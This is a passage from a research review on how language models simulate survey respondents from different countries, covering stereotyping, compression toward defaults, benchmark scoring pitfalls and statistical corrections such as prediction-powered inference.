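In another version, Wang gave every respondent the wrong country name and kept the other facts the same. On questions with ordinary scales, the median correlation between the model's answers and the averages for the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with the wrong name. The wrong name was worse than no name, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The model was therefore using the name, and the right name helped because of something specific to that country.

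However, the answers matched the averages of the country named in the prompt only about as well as those of the real country. Wang concludes that the experiment gives no evidence that the model's accuracy carries over to the named country.

That may be too cautious, because the real averages of the two countries were almost unrelated, with a median correlation of −0.07. A model that ignored the name should therefore have given answers with almost no correlation to the named country's averages. The answers had a correlation of roughly a third with each country, which suggests that the name shifted them toward one country and the remaining facts toward the other.

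None of this shows where the model's picture of each country came from, since a model that had learned survey tables would respond to right and wrong names just as one that had learned common opinions would. Wang therefore uses a neutral term, *country-level assumption*, for the single expectation the model attaches to a name.

Wang thinks the results are evidence against models having accurate knowledge of the survey. A model with that knowledge should get the levels, the order of countries and the distances between them right, and relevant facts about a person should not make it less accurate. But poor accuracy isn't proof of a stereotype, because a model that had learned the survey results imperfectly would make similar errors. Wang also collected no predictions from ordinary people, so we do not know on which of the 42 questions popular belief and the survey disagree.

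### Effects that experiments have established

Researchers can find out how a prompt affects a model by changing the prompt and comparing the answers. They have done this with the country's name, the scale labels, the prompt's language, statements about a region, and personal profiles.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) separates the effect of naming a culture from the effect of writing in its language. The researchers asked ten models from American, European and Chinese companies 63 questions from two values surveys. One of these, the Hofstede survey, combines its questions into six dimensions, such as individualism. The researchers paired 11 countries with languages, such as Iran with Persian, and correlated the models' answers with people's answers across countries.

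| Prompt | Average correlation, Hofstede dimensions | Average correlation, World Values Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| In English, naming the culture | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| In the local language, naming the culture | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| In the local language, naming no culture | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Changing the prompt's language altered the models' answers about as much as naming a culture did, but the changes had little to do with how people in those countries differ. When the prompt already named the culture, changing the language made the models' answers match people's answers less closely. Researchers therefore cannot rely on prompt language to make a simulation more accurate. The study covers only 11 countries, and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

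The researchers also compared each country's whole pattern of answers across 23 questions. Whatever culture the prompt named, the models tended to answer like people in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. For example, when they answered in English as an Indian person, their answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with Americans' answers and only 0.20 with Indians'. Their correlation with Indians' answers was higher, at 0.57, when they answered as an Arab person. This looks more like projecting a default than stereotyping India. Japanese people answered these questions much as Germans did, which makes Japan's place in the group less surprising.

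Some written replies were still crude stereotypes. Answering as a Dutch person, Gemini said its ideal job was leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields, and Llama began several answers as a Russian with "Comrade". So clichés in the wording are a poor guide to a model's numerical answers, which can stay close to its default.

Statements in a prompt can also change what a model predicts about people. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* describes a randomised experiment in which researchers gave four models invented findings that one fictional experience raised life satisfaction and another lowered it. One pair of experiences was hearing unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion. The researchers then asked the models about five situations whose wording fell between the two experiences.

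The findings covered none of these five, but the predictions of GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama changed smoothly across the series. Reversing the findings reversed the slope, and unrelated text produced no slope. Claude 3.5 Haiku responded much more weakly. So at least three of the models extended a claim to new cases because the words were similar.

The same researchers also told Claude that life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan countries than elsewhere. Without this sentence, Claude's predictions, adjusted for personal circumstances, had put Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe level with or above the United States. With it, all four fell clearly below the United States, as they do in the real survey, but the gap was smaller than in the survey. Predictions for Latin America also changed, although the sentence didn't mention that region.

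A general statement about a region can therefore change the answers of many simulated people at once. Claude's original mistake is probably uncommon among laypeople, since someone who pictured Africa as poor and unhappy would have erred in the other direction. But the researchers did not ask laypeople for predictions.

### Adapting to a group at the expense of the person

Personal profiles also affect models' answers. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, using 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and seven models, including GPT-5.1. The models answered 55 questions either with no information about the person or with a profile covering facts such as age, education, occupation and social class. The profile gave the person's continent but not their country, so the results are only indirect evidence about the effect of naming a country.

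For five of the seven models, the profile brought the answers closer to the person's own. The average correlation rose from 0.336 to 0.605 for the larger Llama model, and from 0.584 to 0.613 for GPT-5.1. Wang found almost no match with individuals, but that study compared different people's answers to the same question. Zhong and colleagues compared one person's answers across many questions, so a model can score well by predicting which questions usually get high numbers. The small Qwen model reached 0.599 with no information about the person.

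Zhong and colleagues also compared each person's own answers, and a model's answers for that person, with the typical answers of the person's group. They counted how often the model's answers were closer to the typical ones. Another real member of the group would be closer about half the time. When given profiles, the five models that improved were closer in 55% to 83% of cases. The researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and found that chance could not explain the result. They call this pattern "alignment by stereotyping".

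The name is a little misleading for the question of shared errors, because "typical" means the middle of the group's actual survey answers, not what other people believe about the group. Someone who knows only six or seven facts about a stranger will also guess most accurately by staying near that middle, so a high rate could reflect sensible prediction. Sensible prediction can't fully explain the small Qwen model's result, because its profile answers were closer to the group in 69% of cases even though its match with individuals got worse. The experiment is good evidence of compression within groups, but it doesn't test whether models repeat people's mistaken beliefs.

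When a conversation replaced the profile, the rate fell for all seven models, from 81% to 32% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's answers had moved away from the group, but they hadn't moved closer to the person's own answers. The average correlation between the two fell from 0.613 to 0.539 after a conversation about careers and to 0.574 after one about investments.

### Possible causes in the training data

It is harder to explain why a model comes to associate particular answers with a country. Researchers who study finished models cannot change the training data and compare the results, and companies often keep the data secret. The researchers' explanations are plausible but rest on indirect evidence.

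One explanation is that text describes nations more often than it reports survey answers, so a model given a country's name draws on the country's reputation. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the models ranked countries most accurately on the importance of religion and on whether casual sex and sex before marriage are acceptable. They did worst on questions about science and the importance of politics. People often mention religion and sex when they write about foreign countries. But people's answers also tended to differ more between countries on the questions where the models did well, and large differences are easier to reproduce.

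In the well-being study, the models exaggerated how strongly education and the value people place on democracy are associated with satisfaction, and understated the roles of income and a sense of freedom. The researchers suspect that these errors reflect what people emphasise in writing. Their experiment with invented findings makes this plausible because it shows that models can extend associations in text, but that text was in the prompt rather than the training data. None of these studies measured what the training data contained about each country.

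If a country's reputation does affect a model's answers, it also matters who wrote the text the model learned it from. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites earlier work suggesting that models may learn about other cultures largely through English, and so from an outsider's perspective. That would explain why English prompts worked best, and it would make models more likely to share the errors of English-speaking laypeople. This explanation is still a guess, because models may simply follow instructions better in English.

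### Countries with little text

Models' poor simulations of poorer countries are usually explained by thin coverage in the training data. This is consistent with the well-being study, where errors were larger for countries in which fewer people use the internet. After adjusting for personal circumstances, countries' actual differences from the United States ranged from −2.1 to 1.0 points on the satisfaction scale, while the differences the models predicted mostly stayed between −0.5 and 0.5. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than Americans, but the models predicted that they would be equally or less satisfied.

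Among real respondents, satisfaction rose more steeply with income in less developed countries, but all four models used nearly the same slope for rich and poor countries. A model that had learned mainly from text about rich countries might do this.

Still, these are correlations between countries, and poor countries differ from rich ones in more than the amount of text about them. All the models, and even the ordinary regressions, made their largest errors on people who were dissatisfied with their lives. A country with many dissatisfied people would therefore produce larger errors even if the training data covered it well. The regional gap in estimates of moral values could also reflect other differences between the regions.

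Thin coverage doesn't explain some results well. Meta had tuned its Llama model for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese. But in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the model matched people in the Netherlands and Japan much better than people in India and Brazil. The virtual Global Preference Survey also found no consistent effect of the number of internet users. Thin coverage probably contributes to the errors, but nobody has yet shown how much.

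### The developer's country and post-training

A model might also take on the outlook of the company that built it. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with respondents from both countries. It used the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable.

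All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people on both the World Values Survey questions and the moral questionnaire. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to American respondents was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese respondents, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. On the moral questionnaire, Chinese and American models did not differ detectably. Prompts in Chinese and instructions to answer as a Chinese person only slightly reduced the lean toward American answers.

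The moral questionnaire somewhat exaggerates the American tilt. Even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of other individual Chinese participants. But every model tilted much more strongly than those averages did, so the questionnaire explains only part of the tilt.

Haslett and colleagues offer several speculative reasons why Chinese models might resemble Americans. One is that about half of the text on the internet is in English. Another is that developers may train new models on the output of older American ones, as OpenAI has alleged of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the new models could inherit the older models' values.

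Another possible explanation is *post-training*, in which a developer adjusts a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. Developers commonly reward models for being harmless, and the moral questionnaire's statements about care largely concern harm. American participants and the models gave those statements their highest ratings, while Chinese participants gave them only average ones. Wang also cites research by Santurkar and colleagues in which models tuned with human feedback answered most like wealthier, educated and politically liberal Americans.

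This evidence is more about a model's own answers than its beliefs about other countries. Post-training could shift the model's default answers towards American values with or without changing its beliefs about Chinese people. Researchers could find out by asking one model the same questions about named countries before and after post-training, but none of these studies made that comparison.

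## Consequences for pluralistic alignment, and ways to correct simulations

Developers usually train a chatbot on ratings of its answers, which pushes it towards what the average rater likes. *Pluralistic alignment* means designing AI to serve people with different values. To do that for many countries, developers need to know what people in each country want, and some now get this information from simulated people. If the simulations rely on stereotypes, an effort to serve other cultures could spread them.

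### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.
- *Steerable pluralism*: the model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a philosophy or a culture.
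- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as the members of some population do.

A stereotype would affect each of these differently. Suppose a student in Shanghai asks whether to put her savings into shares or a bank deposit. Suppose also that 60% of students there would choose shares, but most people guess 40%.

An Overton-pluralistic model would make the case for both options. The stereotype of Chinese caution does little harm here, because even someone who believes it would accept that buying shares is reasonable. It could do more harm if the model also reported how popular each option is, which Sorensen and colleagues suggest as a way to avoid false balance. A model that relied on the stereotype would then tell the student that most people like her prefer a deposit.

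With steerable pluralism, a developer might tell the model to advise her as a typical Shanghai student would. A model that relied on the stereotype would recommend the deposit almost every time. Since 40% of students would agree with that advice, no single reply would be wrong, and a developer who read the replies one at a time might not notice the problem. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by a broad attribute risks stereotyping the people it describes. Nationality is very broad, and in Wang's study the country label outweighed everything else in the prompt. Asking for a *typical* student is not entirely neutral either. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that models given a general cultural persona matched some subgroups of the culture better than others, and which subgroups they matched varied between communities.

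If asked the question 1,000 times, a distributionally pluralistic model would choose shares about 600 times, while one that relied on the stereotype would choose them about 400 times. Distributional pluralism is the easiest form to check, because a survey gives the correct proportions. Its drawback, which the other forms avoid, is that the model also repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

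A developer must also decide whose answers count as correct. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the choice of group, which may be a whole population, a country or a subgroup, from the choice between the three forms. For risk-taking, whether a model is judged accurate could depend on whether its answers are compared with those of students or the general population.

### Simulated people in training data

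Developers often train models on *preference data*, in which each example has a prompt, a preferred reply and a worse one. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) made about 500,000 such examples without asking anyone to compare replies. They took the survey answers of 100 real people from each of 20 countries. For each person, a language model invented situations in which someone might ask a chatbot for advice, then wrote one reply that fitted the person's answers and one that did not. If a respondent had put family far above work, the preferred reply would also put family far above work.

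This ties the values in the data to measured preferences, which protects against stereotypes. But a model generated the situations and arguments, and it could have added its own clichés. Agarwal and colleagues checked some examples by hand and found them culturally rich rather than stereotyped.

They then trained a separate copy of a small Llama model for each of five countries and scored its advice on nine cultural dimensions, such as attitudes to hierarchy. Training moved the scores closer to those of each country's managers in an older international study, and the average error fell by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Just naming the user's country in the prompt reduced the error by at most 6.3%.

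People in India, Brazil and Japan also compared replies from the trained and untrained models. They chose the trained model's reply 66% of the time, though the result for Brazil alone could have been due to chance. They were asked which reply was more typical of values in their country, so their answers were non-experts' predictions about what other people there value. People are often wrong about their own nation's character, and a model could do well on this test by matching a country's image of itself. The comparison with the managers' scores is therefore better evidence.

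Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *CAReDiO*, went further and simulated the judges. A language model plays a panel of people who know a culture well, and the panel scores possible answers to a question. The best-scoring answers become training data. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a culture *c*, each simulated judge's score is

log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) − log *p*(*c* | *x*)

This measures how much more strongly the judge associates the question with the culture after seeing the answer. By Bayes' rule, it equals the logarithm of *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) / *p*(*y* | *x*), a ratio that shows how much more common the answer is in that culture than in general. This ratio is close to the measure of representativeness that Jeoung and colleagues used to explain exaggerated beliefs about political parties.

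Suppose 20% of people in a country would give answer A, compared with 5% of people in general, and 80% would give answer B, compared with 60% in general. The ratios are 4 for A and 1.3 for B, so the panel favours A, even though only a minority would give it. The rest of the method adds to this effect by favouring answers that differ from those the model gives for other cultures.

Yao and colleagues deliberately favour distinctive answers because an example that fits every culture teaches a model little about any one of them. Their data covered 15 cultures and improved models' scores on cultural benchmarks with as few as 200 examples. They did not test whether the data exaggerated national differences, but the formula gives some reason to expect it. The probabilities also come from the model, so if they wrongly make an answer look distinctive of a country, the panel will approve it.

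### How a benchmark can reward stereotyping

Benchmarks for cultural alignment often have a model answer as someone from a particular country, then compare its answers with survey data. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) does this with the World Values Survey, and warns that such prompts can make a model more likely to use crude generalisations about a culture.

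Scoring against country averages can reward those generalisations, partly because an average doesn't show how much people disagree. If half of a country's people answer 1 on a ten-point scale and half answer 9, a model that answers 5 for everyone gets a perfect score even though nobody gave that answer.

Some scoring rules penalise a model for showing disagreement. In *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inferences Quality Benchmark for Community Values* (2025), the planned score for each answer is the proportion of people in the community who chose it. If 60% choose shares and 40% choose a deposit, a model that always says "shares" scores 0.60. A model that gives each answer as often as people do averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. The rule favours treating everyone as a member of the majority.

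Measuring distance from the average can also make a model look better aligned than it is when it barely distinguishes between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of most scales. India appeared best aligned by distance alone, presumably because its real scores were also near the middle.

A model would still lose points for repeating a stereotype that gets the average wrong, such as the belief that most Shanghai students prefer a deposit. But if popular belief is roughly right on 80 questions out of 100, a model that copied it would still score well overall, and that score would barely reflect the 20 questions that could reveal the copying. A benchmark could report those questions separately, but its designers would first have to collect lay predictions to find them.

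Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions of answers instead of averages. *Whose Norms?* (2026) supports this by finding that people agreed least when they judged situations set in their own country. Models in the same study could match the majority's choice without matching how divided people were. Comparing distributions would reveal when a model gives everyone the same answer.

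### Training on survey answers

The most direct correction is to train a model on measured preferences. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven open models on questions from the World Values Survey, each paired with a country's name. The training moved the probability a model assigns to each option, before it writes an answer, towards the share of people in that country who had chosen that option.

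They trained on 150 questions and 46 countries, and kept other questions and countries for testing. The table shows results for one of the Llama 3 models, on a scale where 1 means the simulated and real distributions are identical. As a control, they replaced the country in the prompt with a random one.

| Test | Before training | After training, random country | After training, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
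| Familiar questions, unseen African countries | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Unseen questions, familiar countries | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| Unseen questions, unseen African countries | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

The gains are large and extend to unseen countries and questions. The model also improved on a different survey by the Pew Research Center, from 0.613 to 0.755 for countries outside the training data. But this model had the most room to improve, and the version of Llama 3 without instruction training, which started at 0.765 on average, rose only to 0.812.

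Between 76% and 89% of the gains in the table remained when the prompt named a random country. The models had mostly learned how people in general answer surveys, and less about particular countries. Their predictions still differed less between countries than the real answers did.

The unseen countries matter most for the question of shared errors. The training included no measurements for Nigeria, so the model's answers about Nigerians still depended partly on what it already associated with the name. Better average accuracy doesn't establish that those associations became less stereotyped, and the study collected no predictions from laypeople to compare with the model's.

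### Describing people by their values

A researcher can also leave the model unchanged and improve the descriptions of the people it simulates. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels and colleagues (2026) took real respondents' answers to ten questions about values and turned each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". Each simulated person received the ten sentences from one real respondent. The researchers then averaged the simulated answers to 35 other questions from the same survey.

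They tested 12 recent models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, on the United Kingdom and nine places with unusual combinations of values, such as Ghana, Japan and Sweden. For most combinations of model and country, value descriptions predicted national averages better than the country's name or demographic facts did. The improvement was largest for countries that models usually represent poorly, such as Ghana.

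Adding nationality made only a modest difference with value descriptions but a large one with demographic descriptions. This is encouraging, because less has to be inferred from the country label when the prompt describes a person's values. A sentence saying that someone opposes homosexuality could still lead the model to treat the person as conservative about everything, and predictions were worse when the descriptions were not worded to prevent such inferences.

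The simulated answers still varied too little, so Abels and colleagues adjusted the probability *p* of each option, whose position on the scale is *r*:

new probability ∝ *p*^(1/*T*) × exp(*βr*)

Raising *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even, but it also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale, so the researchers choose *β* to move the average back. The adjustment brought the spread of answers much closer to the real one, including on questions they had not used to set *T*. Because it leaves the average unchanged, it can correct compression within a country but not a stereotyped national average.

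Correcting the answers to each question separately also doesn't guarantee realistic simulated people. Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted simulated answers to match Americans' answers question by question, then measured how close each real respondent was to the nearest simulated one. On their measure, a second sample of real people would score 1. The adjustment improved GPT-5.4-nano's score from 1.27 to 1.15, but a simple statistical model of how pairs of answers go together scored 1.04.

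*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a person's answers on some subjects predict their answers on others. Despite the title, all the questions came from one Taiwanese election survey. Three open models predicted each person's answers to 14 questions from that person's demographic details, their answers to 28 other questions, and figures on how the whole population had answered.

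The best language model was right 52% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer was right 47% of the time, and a standard machine-learning method trained on other respondents was right 58% of the time. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, the language models averaged 23% and the standard method 56%. The language models can therefore use some of a person's answers to predict that person's other answers, but not as well as a method trained on people from the same place. Because the study covers only one country, it can't show whether giving a model a person's answers corrects its errors about nations.

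### Combining a small human sample with simulated answers

Another approach accepts that the simulation is wrong and measures by how much. The researcher asks a small sample of real people, simulates those same people, and also simulates a much larger group from the same population. The estimate for the population is

estimate = *λ* × *S*(large group) + [*H* − *λ* × *S*(people asked)]

*H* is the average of the real answers, *S* is the average simulated answer for each group, and *λ* sets how much weight the simulation gets. Statisticians call the method *prediction-powered inference*.

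Suppose a researcher asks 100 students in Shanghai, and 58% choose shares. The model, relying on a stereotype, predicts that 38% of these students would choose shares, and 40% of 10,000 others. With *λ* = 1, the estimate for the larger group is 40 + (58 − 38), or 60%. The stereotype cancels out because it lowers both simulated figures by about the same amount. The simulation contributes only its prediction that the 100 students are 2 percentage points less likely to choose shares than the larger group.

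That suggestion is useful only if the model can distinguish bold students from cautious ones. In this example, the estimate from the 100 real answers alone has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. If the simulated answers are unrelated to the real ones, using them with *λ* = 1 raises the standard error to 6.9 points, so the researcher would do better to ignore the model.

Choosing *λ* from the data avoids this. With a large simulated group, the method then makes a sample of *n* people as informative as one of about *n* / (1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between individuals' real and simulated answers. If *ρ* were 0.28, as Suchecki and Florès found for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the effective sample size would grow by 8.5%. If it were 0.03, the upper limit for Wang's main tests within countries, the increase would be about 0.1%. A poor match with individuals therefore limits how much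 a model can add to a survey, even if it predicts national averages well.

Tests with real survey questions show the same pattern. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used 100 human answers to each of three questions from American surveys. Simulation alone missed the true average by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. After correction with a well-chosen *λ*, the error was between 3% and 5%. Much of that improvement comes from the human answers themselves. Adding the simulation was equivalent to having 1% to 7% more human answers on average. With *λ* fixed at 1, it was equivalent to having 32% to 43% fewer.

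In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) applied a version of the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys. When estimating averages, using the best language models was equivalent to adding less than 3% more respondents. Using ordinary machine learning trained on earlier years of the surveys was equivalent to adding 12% for health questions and 7.5% for opinion questions. A language model may still help with a new question with no earlier data. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a standard method trained on 1,000 respondents.

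Researchers can use the method without knowing why a model is wrong, so it works equally well for stereotypes, projection and compression. But the human sample must represent the population, and researchers need a new one for every country and question. Krsteski and colleagues also point out that the method corrects only the estimate, not the individual simulated answers. It therefore doesn't help developers who want to use simulated people for training data.

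| Method | Human data it needs | Tested on unseen questions? | Tested on unseen countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on survey answers (Cao and colleagues) | Past surveys from many countries | Yes | Yes |
| Value descriptions (Abels and colleagues) | Individual answers from the target country | Yes | No, each country supplies its own respondents |
| Personal answers on other subjects (Ku and colleagues) | Individual answers and population figures | Yes | No, Taiwan only |
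| Human sample plus simulation (Krsteski and colleagues; Wei and Zhu) | New answers to the same question | Not applicable | No, United States only |

### Simulating people or asking them

Supporters of simulation mostly recommend it for early exploration, where mistakes do less harm because researchers collect real answers later. Some also hope to use it to learn about places that researchers seldom survey. *Beyond WEIRD* (2025) compared real and GPT-4-simulated answers about sustainability, financial knowledge and women's employment in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. On average, the simulated answers were reasonably similar to the real ones in all three countries, but they tended to correlate less strongly with them in the two Gulf states.

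The case for using simulations in places without surveys is weaker than the case for using them for exploration. There are no measurements to check the simulations against, and most of the corrections need data from the country concerned. The exception is training on other countries' surveys, which improves predictions but doesn't make them reliable.

When researchers use simulated people to explore which policy or message to choose, a simulation that matches survey data could still lead them to the wrong one. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants in a real experiment on climate attitudes in 62 countries. Three older, inexpensive models predicted people's answers almost as accurately as simple regressions did. But the models' estimates of how much each message had changed people's answers were off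 by about 9 percentage points, compared with just over 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the realism of the simulated answers was only weakly correlated (0.10) with the accuracy of the estimated effects.

The alternative is to ask people directly. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Each described their values and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held several conversations, some of them about values or controversial subjects. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and links each rating to information about the person who gave it. Participants judged the replies for themselves, so no one had to guess what others in their country would like.

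PRISM also gives a reason to be careful with preference data derived from surveys. What participants said they wanted from a chatbot was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring a reply. Those questions concerned qualities such as accuracy and fluency, so the gap may be smaller for moral values. Still, a dataset like PLURAL has to assume that people's survey answers predict which reply they would choose, and those answers may be a poor guide.

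Asking people also has limits. Kirk and colleagues recruited English speakers through an online work platform and acknowledge that their sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Agarwal and colleagues add that more than 40% of its participants came from the United States or Britain. An English-speaking online worker in Nigeria may differ from most Nigerians as much as a simulated Nigerian does, though researchers can measure and partly correct the worker's differences.

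Agarwal and colleagues also compared their survey-based model with one trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of direct feedback from people in five countries. Indian evaluators chose the survey-based model's reply 62% of the time, while the result for Brazil was close to even. The evaluators were again judging what was typical of their country, so the comparison doesn't show which model Indians would rather use.

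Cost is a weaker argument for simulation than it may seem. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, or roughly £16,000 in total before recruitment fees and staff time. National surveys cost far more, but a developer can afford to ask a few hundred people in each of its main markets, which would be enough to check a simulation on the questions where stereotypes matter most.

### Knowing a misperception without adopting it

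Completely removing a stereotype from a model would also be undesirable. If an American asks whether Chinese people are more cautious with money, a good answer would give both the common belief and the measurements, so a model needs to know both and distinguish them. A developer could check this by asking the model for each separately, whereas the study of climate misperceptions asked only about beliefs.

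The corrections above would not necessarily teach a model the difference between people's values and what others believe those values are. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately left out survey questions about how respondents see the world and kept those about what people ought to do. Training on such data might move a model's answers towards measured values, but the data contain nothing about what people wrongly believe of one another. A developer who wanted a model to learn both could add lay people's predictions of others' answers to the training data, labelled as predictions and paired with the measured answers.
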